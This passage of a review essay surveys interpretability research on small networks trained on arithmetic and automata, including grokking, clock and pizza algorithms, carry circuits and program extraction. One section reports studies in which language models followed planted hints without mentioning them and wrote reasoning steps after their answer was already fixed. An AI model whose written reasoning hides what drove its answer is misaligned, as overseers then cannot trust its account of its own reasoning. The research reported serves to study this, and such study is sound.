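Once the network has written the middle step, it can reach the answer in two ways. It can subtract 19 from the written 18, modulo 97, or it can work out the whole expression again from the question. Both methods give 96, so correct working followed by a correct answer does not show which one the network used. An experimenter can find out by changing the written 18 to 50. The network will then answer 31 if it uses the written step, and still answer 96 if it ignores it.

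When the training data contained no errors, both methods fitted the data perfectly, yet the networks used the written step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simplicity, since working from the written step takes one operation and working from the question takes two. This qualifies the first premise, because the networks' inductive bias determined which rule they learned when the data did not, and in this case it favoured the rule that people could read.

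Errors in the training data reversed the result. In one experiment, 1 per cent of the questions and 10 per cent of the written steps had a number replaced at random, while the final answers stayed right. Relying on the written step therefore gave a wrong answer about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for relying on the question. The network first learned to use the step, then its predictions became uncertain whenever the step and the question disagreed, and finally it ignored the step. Its working became less faithful while its training loss kept falling. When a harder question widened the gap in difficulty between the two methods, it took more errors to make networks switch.

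*Lie to Me* (2026) describes similar tests for language models, in which researchers cut short or reword the model's written working, or insert a mistake into it, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers also put hints in the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the hint changes the answer, faithful working should mention it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it, and some went on writing steps long after their answer was fixed.

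The same review notes, however, that a model's written working tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model may know the sum of two small numbers without writing anything, but it probably needs written working to add two 100-digit numbers, so its working is more likely to be faithful on the long sums, where most of the failures are. *Lie to Me* reports that one study found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the study used only one type of hint and one benchmark.

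### Explanations that hold only on familiar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested the second premise in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, for example by reducing its long lists of internal numbers to the few combinations that vary most. They then treat the simplified network as a stand-in for the original, which is safe only if the two behave alike.

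Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network must find the most recent bracket that is still open, which it does using the attention in its second layer. When the researchers reduced the vectors used to compute this attention to four dimensions, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements from the training data. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's. An explanation based on the simplified network would have predicted failures that did not occur.

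Another simplification hid some of the original model's failures. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the position with the highest score. The simplified model closely matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original got about 75 per cent of predictions right and the simplified model did slightly better. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but also attended to others, which caused errors. Describing its method as "find the last open bracket" leaves out this cause.

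A simplification that keeps whatever varies most can lose a feature that matters. In an MLP studied in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two components were enough to identify an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four. A check on familiar inputs will not reveal the loss if those inputs require only the easy feature.

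The problem also appeared in four-layer transformers that predicted the next character of Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same when the original model was right. For words that had appeared earlier in the same function, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in other programming languages. Agreement did not fall on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. Testing an explanation on unfamiliar inputs therefore does not always reveal its flaws.

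Attributions have failed comparable checks. Friedman and colleagues cite studies of image networks in which explanations changed after imperceptible changes to the picture, or stayed the same after meaningful ones. In other studies, researchers altered a network's attention weights without affecting its predictions, which suggests that the weights alone are a poor guide to what the network relied on.

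### Many explanations of one small network

Testing every possible input does not remove the ambiguity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR, which has only four possible inputs, to which they added a little noise. The network was small enough for them to list its possible explanations in two ways.

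They first looked for circuits by deleting everything outside a chosen part of the network and checking whether the remainder still computed XOR. They found 85 parts that did so perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that agreed with the unit's actual values. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

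Some of these readings differ very little. In a circuit from another XOR network, one unit, u, is on when the two inputs are equal, and another, v, is on unless both inputs are 1. The output can be read as "not u" or as "v and not u". These differ only when u and v are both off, which never happens, because the inputs cannot be different and both be 1. Anyone who only wants to know what the circuit computes can use either reading, but the two imply different results if someone switches v off. For the inputs 0 and 1, the output would stay at 1 under the first reading and change to 0 under the second. An explanation meant to guide repairs has to give the correct result of such a change.

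The second method starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "A and B", and answers 1 if the first is true and the second false. To test whether some units represent "A or B", researchers run the network on one input, copy the values of those units and insert them into a run on another input. If the units do represent "A or B", copying their values from (0, 0) into a run on (1, 0) should change the output from 1 to 0, because "A or B" becomes false. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found that 159 ways of matching them to the network passed this test for every pair of inputs, including at least one for each algorithm.

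The number of explanations increased with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

These are toy networks, and the XOR network made no mistakes, so the experiment does not show how many explanations of a failure would survive. But work on larger networks supports a similar conclusion. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the input data or the search settings produced very different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes similar instability when researchers replace their examples with equivalent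 ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its own circuits were not interchangeable, which matters because the variation would be harmless if the different circuits all did the same job.

A failure may also have more than one acceptable explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. If two explanations of a network predict the same failures and suggest the same repairs, we don't need to choose between them. Otherwise, we can test them on the inputs or repairs where they differ.

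### Predicting wrong answers from inside the network

Knowledge of a network's internal computation can help to predict its mistakes, as Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one of their five tasks, the model has to say whether a price lies between two limits. Earlier research supplied an account of how a model does this: it compares the price with each limit and combines the results. The method has four steps:

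1. Use familiar questions to locate a comparison inside the network.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar question and copy the internal result of that comparison.
3. Insert the result into runs on several familiar questions.
4. Check whether the answers change as the account implies. The more often they do, the more likely it is that the answer to the unfamiliar question is right.

Huang and colleagues measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. When they changed the currency format in the price questions, their method reached 86 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the model's own confidence. When they changed the language in a task of completing a sentence with the right name, the figures were almost 100 and 77 per cent. Their method did best on eight of ten such changes. It had no advantage over confidence on familiar multiple-choice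 exam questions, where researchers know only part of the mechanism.

This is good evidence that explanations of trained networks can be useful outside the training distribution. But the method meets only part of the standard. It requires running the model on each new question, so it flags answers that are probably wrong but does not describe in advance which questions the model will fail. It also does not identify a repair.

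The results also suggest a way to choose between rival explanations. Some internal locations did very well on the copying test but predicted wrong answers poorly, probably because the model computes the values there correctly whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues propose that when two locations do equally well on the test, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts mistakes.

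### Explaining networks afterwards or building readable ones

Researchers disagree about whether to explain networks after training or to build systems whose operations people can read from the start. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

Walid Saba takes a stronger position in BLOG@CACM's *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*. He imagines two robots working out 3 × (5 + 2). One has definitions of addition and multiplication, so it can explain its answer and handle any other numbers. The other has learned from examples and looks for something similar among them. Saba argues that neural networks cannot be explained because they break their inputs into fragments with no meaning of their own, and that they will always fail outside their training distribution.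 He accepts learned modules for tasks such as image recognition, as parts of a larger system that reasons with symbols.

"Always" is too strong, because the small network of Papazov and colleagues added numbers hundreds of times longer than those in its training data, and Huang and colleagues showed that some internal parts of a network have a usable meaning. But Saba is right about an important difference. Anyone who knows the first robot's definitions can predict its answer to any sum, and nobody can yet do this for a large trained network by examining its parameters.

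The case for explaining networks after training is mainly practical. Many networks are already in use, and for many of their tasks nobody knows how to write readable rules. Researchers who explain networks this way have to deal with unstable circuits and misleading simplifications, which designers can largely avoid by choosing the operations themselves.

Fujisawa and Kanai want systems that behave like short, readable algorithms, and they distinguish this aim from the analysis of trained networks. They argue that dividing a task into subtasks is itself a way of explaining it, and makes it easy to see where a system fails. Suppose an adding system records the two digits and incoming carry for each column, followed by the digit it writes and the outgoing carry:

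(7, 5, 0) → (2, 1)
(4, 5, 1) → (0, 0)

The second line should end in (0, 1). If the system always uses the same table of rules, we can infer from this line that every sum in which 4 + 5 has an incoming carry will be wrong, and that correcting one entry in the table will fix them all.

Fujisawa and Kanai caution that steps nobody outside a system can observe can affect its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs but do not make it easier to explain. They add that restricting a system to a fixed set of operations makes it predictable within limits but does not reveal why it chose one of them. If an adding system can either process the next column or stop, and it stops a column too early, its record shows that it stopped but not why. When a trained network makes that choice, researchers still have to explain the network afterwards.

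The experiments of Wang and colleagues suggest that even visible steps may have no effect on the answer. A designer can prevent this by giving the final stage of the system only the written step, not the original question. The answer then has to come from the step, but the designer must know in advance what information each step needs to contain.

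## What has been found inside networks trained on arithmetic and automata

Researchers have to reconstruct a network's steps from its parameters unless the network was designed to make those steps readable. They have done this for several small networks, each trained on a single task. Most of these studies explain how a network gets its answers right, and a few also explain its mistakes.

### Grokking and the clock

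In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo a fixed number (the arithmetic of a clock) and similar tasks. Accuracy on held-out examples often rose sharply long after the networks had got every training example right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted all of these but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed improvement occurred consistently across random seeds, but only with regularisation, in this case weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero.

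The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with two standard identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b
sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

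For 10 the cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.87, and for 3 they are 0 and 1. The identities combine these to give 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30°. Each possible answer is scored by the cosine of the angle between it and 30°. The right answer, 1, has a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 have scores of 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, has a score of −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close for a reliable choice. The network therefore uses five circles at once, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart respectively. Researchers call these spacings frequencies. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

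Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting frequencies from the network. Deleting the five main ones left it no better than chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved its performance. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, and the loss on held-out pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. These results are strong evidence for the account, because it reproduces the network's behaviour and identifies parts the network does not need.

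The same analysis explains the delay. At various points in training, Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five frequencies present, and again with only those five removed. They found that the network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the circular mechanism alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after weight decay removed the memorised part, so for a while the network contained a correct method but still got most new pairs wrong. Both solutions fitted the training data, and weight decay favoured the general one.

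*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a later account of the same process in two-layer networks without attention. It attributes the choice of frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training strengthens whichever parts of a network happened to start out well placed.

None of this involves inputs outside the training distribution. The network has a separate learned vector for each number from 0 to 112 and none for 113. In arithmetic modulo 113, 113 is equivalent to 0, but the network has no rule for placing a new number on its circles.

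### The pizza and the dispute about it

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that some networks solve the same task differently. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. One, with ordinary attention, behaved like the clock. The other gave fixed, equal attention to both numbers, so it could not use attention to multiply cosines and sines. They concluded that this second network used the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle.

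The table shows how this works on a 12-hour clock of radius 1.

| Pair | Sum modulo 12 | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | 195° | 0.71 |
| 3 and 10 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

The directions 15° and 195° are opposite ends of one line through the centre, and every pair with the sum 1 has its midpoint on this line. The network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, like finding the right pair of opposite slices in a pizza. But if the two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and so does not identify the sum.

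The score for the right answer should therefore shrink as the midpoint approaches the centre, whereas in the clock algorithm it should not depend on the distance between the numbers. Zhong and colleagues found that scores did shrink this way in the network with fixed attention. When they kept only one of the network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula explained 75 per cent.

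The account also predicts when the network will make mistakes. With a single circle, the network got only 32.8 per cent of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the two numbers. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, because each circle's signal is weakest at a different distance. On the three main circles, consecutive numbers were 17, 3 and 44 places apart. If the two numbers in a sum differ by 26, the formula gives the first circle only about 3 per cent of its full signal, but the second keeps 53 per cent and the third 34 per cent. The predicted weaknesses were confirmed in a network limited to one circle, but they are largely hidden in the intact network.

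Two later papers dispute that there are two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention, including those in the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The supposed clock had the same disc of midpoints as the pizza, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in both. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also proposes a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the network, each circle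 gives approximate information of this kind, and only the right answer is consistent with all the circles.

Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the final scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues relied on an earlier stage of the computation. Both groups accept that the networks combine several circles. They disagreed about whether two small networks use the same method, even though they could try all 3,481 possible inputs and inspect every parameter.

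### Which carries a small transformer misses

In work on ordinary addition, researchers used a network's circuit for carries to find sums that it got wrong. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. The training data covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, and the network wrote its answers from left to right. This order is awkward because each digit can depend on a carry from columns whose digits the network has not yet written.

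According to Quirke and Barez, the network computes a digit in the middle of the answer from three columns:

1. One head adds the two digits in the column itself and ignores any carry.
2. Another checks whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, exactly 9, or less.
3. The third checks whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more.
4. The MLP combines the three results, which have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, into one digit.

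A column that adds up to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one. The network can therefore follow a carry through one such column but not through two. In 45 + 55, the hundreds digit depends on a 9 in the tens and a 10 in the units, and the network takes both into account. In 445 + 555, the thousands digit depends on a 9 in the hundreds, a 9 in the tens and a 10 in the units, which is one more column than the network can take into account. Following these steps strictly for 445 + 555 gives 0 instead of 1000.

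As predicted, Quirke and Barez found that the loss was low on sums like 45 + 55 and high on sums like 445 + 555. When they replaced the output of the head that adds the digits with its average, the loss on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08, as expected, because those heads matter only for carries.

If every digit followed these steps, the network would get about 1.4 per cent of random five-digit sums wrong, so a test on random sums could easily miss the problem. A similar network trained on 15-digit sums would get nearly 6 per cent wrong, because longer numbers have more places where such a chain can occur. The explanation also supports a known remedy, writing the digits in reverse.

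Quirke and Barez did not test whether the MLP stores the 60 combinations, and they could not fully explain how the network computes the first two digits of the answer. The mistakes occur on sums of the length used in training, so the circuit does not explain why networks fail on longer numbers.

*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) compares the mechanism in two-layer models with a full adder, an electronic circuit that applies the column rules of addition to binary digits. The transformers add the digits at one position while already collecting information about other columns, rather than simply repeating the operation from right to left.

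*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) traces carries in models for numbers of 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 digits. These models first compute whether each column produces a carry by itself, and resolve chains of carries only just before they output the digit affected. Changing only the carry that determines a digit altered that digit and no other. No single part of the network was necessary for this, because the carry arrived by several routes, so researchers who deleted one part at a time could have missed the mechanism.

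### The running sum in multiplication

Multiplication is harder for transformers to learn than addition. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) explains why by comparing a network that failed to learn it with one that succeeded. Both networks had two layers with four attention heads each, and both were trained to multiply two four-digit numbers, writing the units first.

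One network trained only on questions and answers. It got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but fewer than 1 per cent of complete products, and a 12-layer network did no better. The other trained with implicit chain of thought, which starts with examples that include the full working and gradually removes it until only the questions and answers remain. This network got every test product right without writing any working.

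To multiply by columns, a network has to add several products of digits and a carry, a total that Bai and colleagues call the running sum. Its last digit goes into the answer and the rest carries over to the next column. The table shows the steps of one of their examples, 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, and which digits the failing network learned.

| Answer digit, from the right | Products of digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written | Learned from answers alone |
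|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Early |
| 2nd | 1×1 + 3×5 | 0 | 16 | 6 | Early |
| 3rd | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 1 | 19 | 9 | Later |
| 4th | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 | Never |
| 5th | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 4 | 27 | 7 | Never |
| 6th | 3×5 + 8×0 | 2 | 17 | 7 | Never |
| 7th | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 | Never |
| 8th | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | Early |

The fourth digit of the product, counting from the right, depends on all of the rightmost four digits of both numbers. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency because the network has to gather information from many separate positions. The seventh digit requires multiplying only one new pair of digits, but its carry depends on all the earlier columns. The eighth is probably easy because the leading digits of the two numbers usually give a good estimate of it.

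Bai and colleagues changed one digit in the question at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful network, early digits influenced the middle of the answer as they should, but in the failing network some of these effects were missing. The researchers also trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a particular quantity from a network's internal numbers. The probes recovered the running sum far more accurately from the successful network.

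That network computes the running sum in two stages. In the first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each number, which lets it store information about their product at an earlier position in the text. The second layer then collects the products needed for each digit of the answer. For the third digit, it attends to the positions that hold the three products for that column and to others that contribute to the carry. The network represents the ten digits as corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other, so it uses circles as the network for modular addition does.

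The most convincing test of this diagnosis was an attempt to fix the failing network. Bai and colleagues again trained a two-layer network without written working, but added a second loss that trained two attention heads to predict the running sum at each step. The network then got 99 per cent of products right, which showed that the failing network had lacked the running sum and that learning it was enough to fix the problem.

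However, the success of the repair does not prove that distance itself is the obstacle. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that long-range dependency comes from the way the computation is laid out. Each step of long multiplication on paper is local, involving only two digits and a carry. The two views are compatible if Bai and colleagues are describing a transformer that has to produce each digit directly, while the later paper is describing a layout that would avoid the problem. Mohsenvand's tests support this reading, since large models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits when they had room to write out their working. Bai and colleagues used only four-digit numbers, so their findings explain why the network did not learn the task, but not why a network that has learned it might fail on longer numbers.

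### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and their mechanisms for it are less tidy than those of the small networks. Bai and colleagues cite two studies of these mechanisms. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that large language models use trigonometry to add, representing digits as waves, much as the small networks do. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) described the models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Both can be true, because a model can represent numbers as waves and still rely on many partial rules to turn them into an answer. But a bag of heuristics may fail wherever no heuristic applies, while a general trigonometric method should work for every number it can represent accurately.

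*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) looks for separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. One experiment copies the internal values of the units circuit from a run on 347 + 415 = 762 into a run on 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should change to 572 if the circuit holds only the units digit, or to 582 if it also supplies the carry from 7 + 5. The paper concludes that sums with carries use the same mechanisms as sums without them, and that addition and subtraction have largely distinct circuits.

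### From weights to programs

A circuit usually describes a network's behaviour on inputs of one length or form, whereas a program can apply to inputs of any length. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning a trained transformer into a readable program. The program is written in D-RASP, a language related to RASP-L and C-RASP. Its instructions correspond directly to attention and MLPs.

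The method first translates every path through the network into lines of code. The translation is exact if a fixed rescaling can replace the transformer's layer normalisation, an operation that rescales the internal numbers at each position by an amount that depends on the input. The first program can be enormous, so the method then deletes lines that have little effect and replaces learned tables of numbers with simple instructions such as "find the same symbol". Huang, Bakalova and colleagues count the result as a success if the program gives the same output as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

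Two networks learned to find the most frequent symbol in a string. The programs representing them initially had 56 and 16,201,616 lines, but both shrank to three. The three-line program calculates each symbol's share of the string and picks the symbol with the largest share.

Other programs confirmed mechanisms that researchers had predicted from theory. To copy a string without repeated symbols, the network uses the method that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had proposed. To sort numbers, it looks for the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. For brackets at most four deep, it allows another opening bracket only if

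share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of the start marker

This checks that fewer than four brackets are open. In training, the network learned the same use of a start marker that theorists rely on to turn C-RASP programs into transformers.

### Where extraction worked and failed

The bracket task is one of 17 involving finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. In early trials, networks trained to tell valid strings from invalid ones learned shortcuts on the bracket task, even when the invalid strings were designed to be difficult. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues therefore trained the networks to list every symbol that could follow each position. All the training strings had at most 50 symbols. The table shows some of the results.

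| Task | Correct, up to 50 symbols | Correct, 101–150 symbols | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 100% | 99.7% | Yes |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 100% | 99.1% | Yes |
| Sorting | 97.8% | 100% | Yes |
| Brackets, at most 4 deep | 100% | 98.3% | Yes |
| Brackets, at most 3 deep | 100% | 100% | No |
| Last symbol other than 2 is a 0 | 100% | 100% | No |
| Parity | 93.9% | 63.2% | No |
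| Even length and an even number of 1s | 98.9% | 21.6% | No |
| Binary addition | 50.0% | 0.0% | No |

Networks generalised to longer inputs on eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, and extraction produced a program for all eight. Extraction failed on the other three tasks, parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. Networks generalised on 14 of the 17 automaton tasks, and extraction produced a program for nine of those 14 but for none of the other three. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues take this as the most direct evidence so far that transformers which generalise to longer inputs often do so by running short programs.

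A failed extraction is weak evidence that no short program exists. The method succeeded for brackets nested at most 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for a maximum depth of 3, even though that network was perfect at every tested length and a nearly identical program would work. Layer normalisation was the obstacle in all five cases where a network generalised but the method could not extract a program.

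Extraction also matched generalisation less closely when Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. In one task that involves copying, all ten networks generalised but only seven yielded programs. In another, which interleaves several majority votes, two yielded programs although none generalised.

The task in the table about the last symbol other than 2 resembles a flip-flop, an electronic memory cell that keeps a bit until something overwrites it. A 0 or a 1 sets the memory and a 2 leaves it alone. Liu, Ash and colleagues studied tasks of this kind in 2023 and called transformers' lapses on them "attention glitches". The perfect score in the table is surprising because transformers failed the same task, with different letters, in the 2024 experiments of Huang, Yang and colleagues, and the reason for the difference is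 unclear. The score depends on how many long runs of 2s the test contains. If all three symbols are random and equally common, the chance that a run of ten 2s starts at any given position is 1 in 59,049, so a network could score almost perfectly without remembering a symbol for long.

### Which failures the mechanisms explain

Two of these mechanisms explain mistakes by intact networks. One explains why the one-layer adder misses chains of carries, and the other why the multiplying network never learns the middle digits. Both networks make these mistakes on inputs of the same length as in training. The pizza algorithm's weak spots appear clearly only after researchers remove some of its circles. None of these results explains why a network that does well on short inputs fails on longer ones.

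Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also tried to simplify six networks that were at least 99.4 per cent accurate at the training lengths but did badly on longer inputs. This time a program had to match the network only on strings of up to 50 symbols, and not on longer ones. Three of the six could then be simplified, but the other three still could not. A network can therefore score almost perfectly at familiar lengths using a computation for which the method finds no short description.

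The three simplified versions did not explain the failures either, because they no longer behaved like the original networks on longer inputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues found that layer normalisation began to matter at those lengths, which is a clue to the source of the failures. Even a successful extraction may leave out the network's mistakes, since the program's output can differ from the network's on up to 10 per cent of inputs. The network that handles brackets nested four deep is wrong on only 1.7 per cent of long strings, so a program could meet the standard without reproducing any of those errors.

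## Exact rules, modules and the designer's share of the solution

Even a successful extraction does not show whether a network has learned the exact rule or only an approximation. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that systems meant to reason should aim for exact learning, which means answering correctly on every valid input. This is equivalent to zero OOD risk under any test distribution, because a distribution could consist entirely of one input that the system gets wrong.

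Random tests are a poor way to check whether a network has learned an exact rule. Suppose a network should compute whether the first of two 20-bit numbers is at least as large as the second, but has learned to compute whether it is strictly larger. The two rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens in one random pair in 2^20, or about a million. A test of 100,000 random pairs has about a 91 per cent chance of containing no equal pair, in which case the network would get a perfect score.

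Random training examples are no better. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than about 524,000 of them (half of 2^20), any learner will fail to identify one of these two rules at least a quarter of the time. The examples come from the whole range of inputs, so a gap in the training distribution does not cause the failure.

### Exactness at inference

Another approach is to examine what a system computes instead of counting its mistakes. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) propose that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation at inference, when it produces an answer, is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. They say that this criterion is not a theorem. The paper is a preprint from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it.

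A model is structurally equivalent to a process if its parts and operations correspond to those of the process in a way that preserves every relation between them for every input. A program that multiplies x by itself is structurally equivalent to squaring. A ReLU network can be equivalent to |x| but not to squaring, however small its error in the training range, because its output consists of straight pieces.

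The training data must also show the whole structure. A ReLU network can represent a zigzag line with fifty teeth, but it will not learn all fifty if it is trained on only three.

The criterion doesn't restrict how a system finds the right structure. The system can use gradient descent or a neural network that generates candidate rules, as long as it uses only the resulting rule to answer.

### Exact does not mean discrete

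Rocha and colleagues illustrate exactness with the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Suppose Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Cal's. We can record this in a table with a 1 for every true statement and a 0 for every false one:

| Parent | Child: Ann | Child: Ben | Child: Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

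To check whether Ann is Cal's grandparent, we go through the possible people in the middle, multiply the two entries for each and add the results. Through Ann this gives 0 × 0, through Ben 1 × 1 and through Cal 0 × 0. The total is 1, so the answer is yes. (A total above 1 would also count as 1.)

The same operation works with probabilities. If the chance of rain is 0.3, and a train is late half the time when it rains and a tenth of the time when it doesn't, the chance of a late train is

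0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

This answer is exact, given the probabilities, even though it is not 0 or 1. A neural network that outputs only yes or no can still be inexact, because the boundary it learns between the two depends on the particular training data.

### Three systems that combine logic and learning

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules. Rocha and colleagues apply their criterion to three of them.

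In Logic Tensor Networks, neural networks estimate how true each basic statement is on a scale from 0 to 1, and training adjusts them to agree with logical rules. To judge a statement about new people, the networks must run on people unlike those in the training data, where their estimates may be arbitrary. Multiplying estimates is also a doubtful way to represent "and". If a statement has a probability of 0.5, joining it to itself with "and" should leave the probability at 0.5, but multiplying gives 0.25. Logic Tensor Networks therefore fail the criterion, though Rocha and colleagues did not examine a separate mode in which the system proves statements by refutation.

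Differentiable inductive logic programming uses gradient descent to adjust its weights during training and pushes them towards 0 or 1. It then writes out the resulting logical rule and discards the network. Its developers, Evans and Grefenstette, trained it on whole numbers from 0 to 6 and reported that the learned program worked on numbers of any size.

Domingos's language Tensor Logic also passes, but only under certain conditions. It applies rules by multiplying tables like the one above, and it can represent each entity by a list of learned numbers. A temperature setting determines how far a fact about one entity carries over to similar ones. At temperature zero, each entity is similar only to itself, so the calculation matches the one with the table of 0s and 1s. But a new person needs a new row and column, so the system is exact only for a fixed set of entities unless it has an external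 memory or someone extracts the rule.

A system can still learn a wrong rule and will apply it as exactly as a right one, but someone can then read the rule and correct it.

### Fitted components on the path to an answer

Most neural architectures contain an MLP, yet they do not all fail on the same inputs. Rocha and colleagues explain this with a rule about paths. An output inherits the limits of every fitted component on the path that computes it, and components off that path do not affect it.

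They tested this on the function 1/r², where r is the distance of a point from the centre. One group of networks had the symmetry built in: they received only r, so the direction of the point could not affect their answers. Their error was 0.049 on familiar points and 0.046 in new directions. The symmetry did not help at new distances, where the answer depended on the fitted part, and their error rose to 4.88, compared with 2.42 for ordinary networks.

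### Distant points with known answers

Rocha and colleagues also argue that a model with an exact rule can identify which inputs far from its training data have answers that the data already determine. They used the function sin(x² + y²), which depends only on u = x² + y², the squared distance from the centre. The training set contained 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2, and the test points lay between 2.2 and 4.

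A symbolic search, which tries out formulas built from a fixed set of operations, recovered the formula from the training data. The sine function repeats whenever u increases by 2π (about 6.28), so some distant points must have the same values as points in the training region. At distance 3, for example, u is 9. Subtracting 6.28 gives 2.72, which corresponds to a distance of 1.65, inside the training region. At distance 2.5, which is closer to the training data, u is 6.25 and has no counterpart in that region.

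The training data cover values of u from 1 to 4.84, and the test region runs from 4.84 to 16. The training range repeats within the test region from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16. These repetitions make up 56.2 per cent of the test region and contained 56.3 per cent of the test points. On those points, the formula's error was about 10^−16, the limit of the computer's precision.

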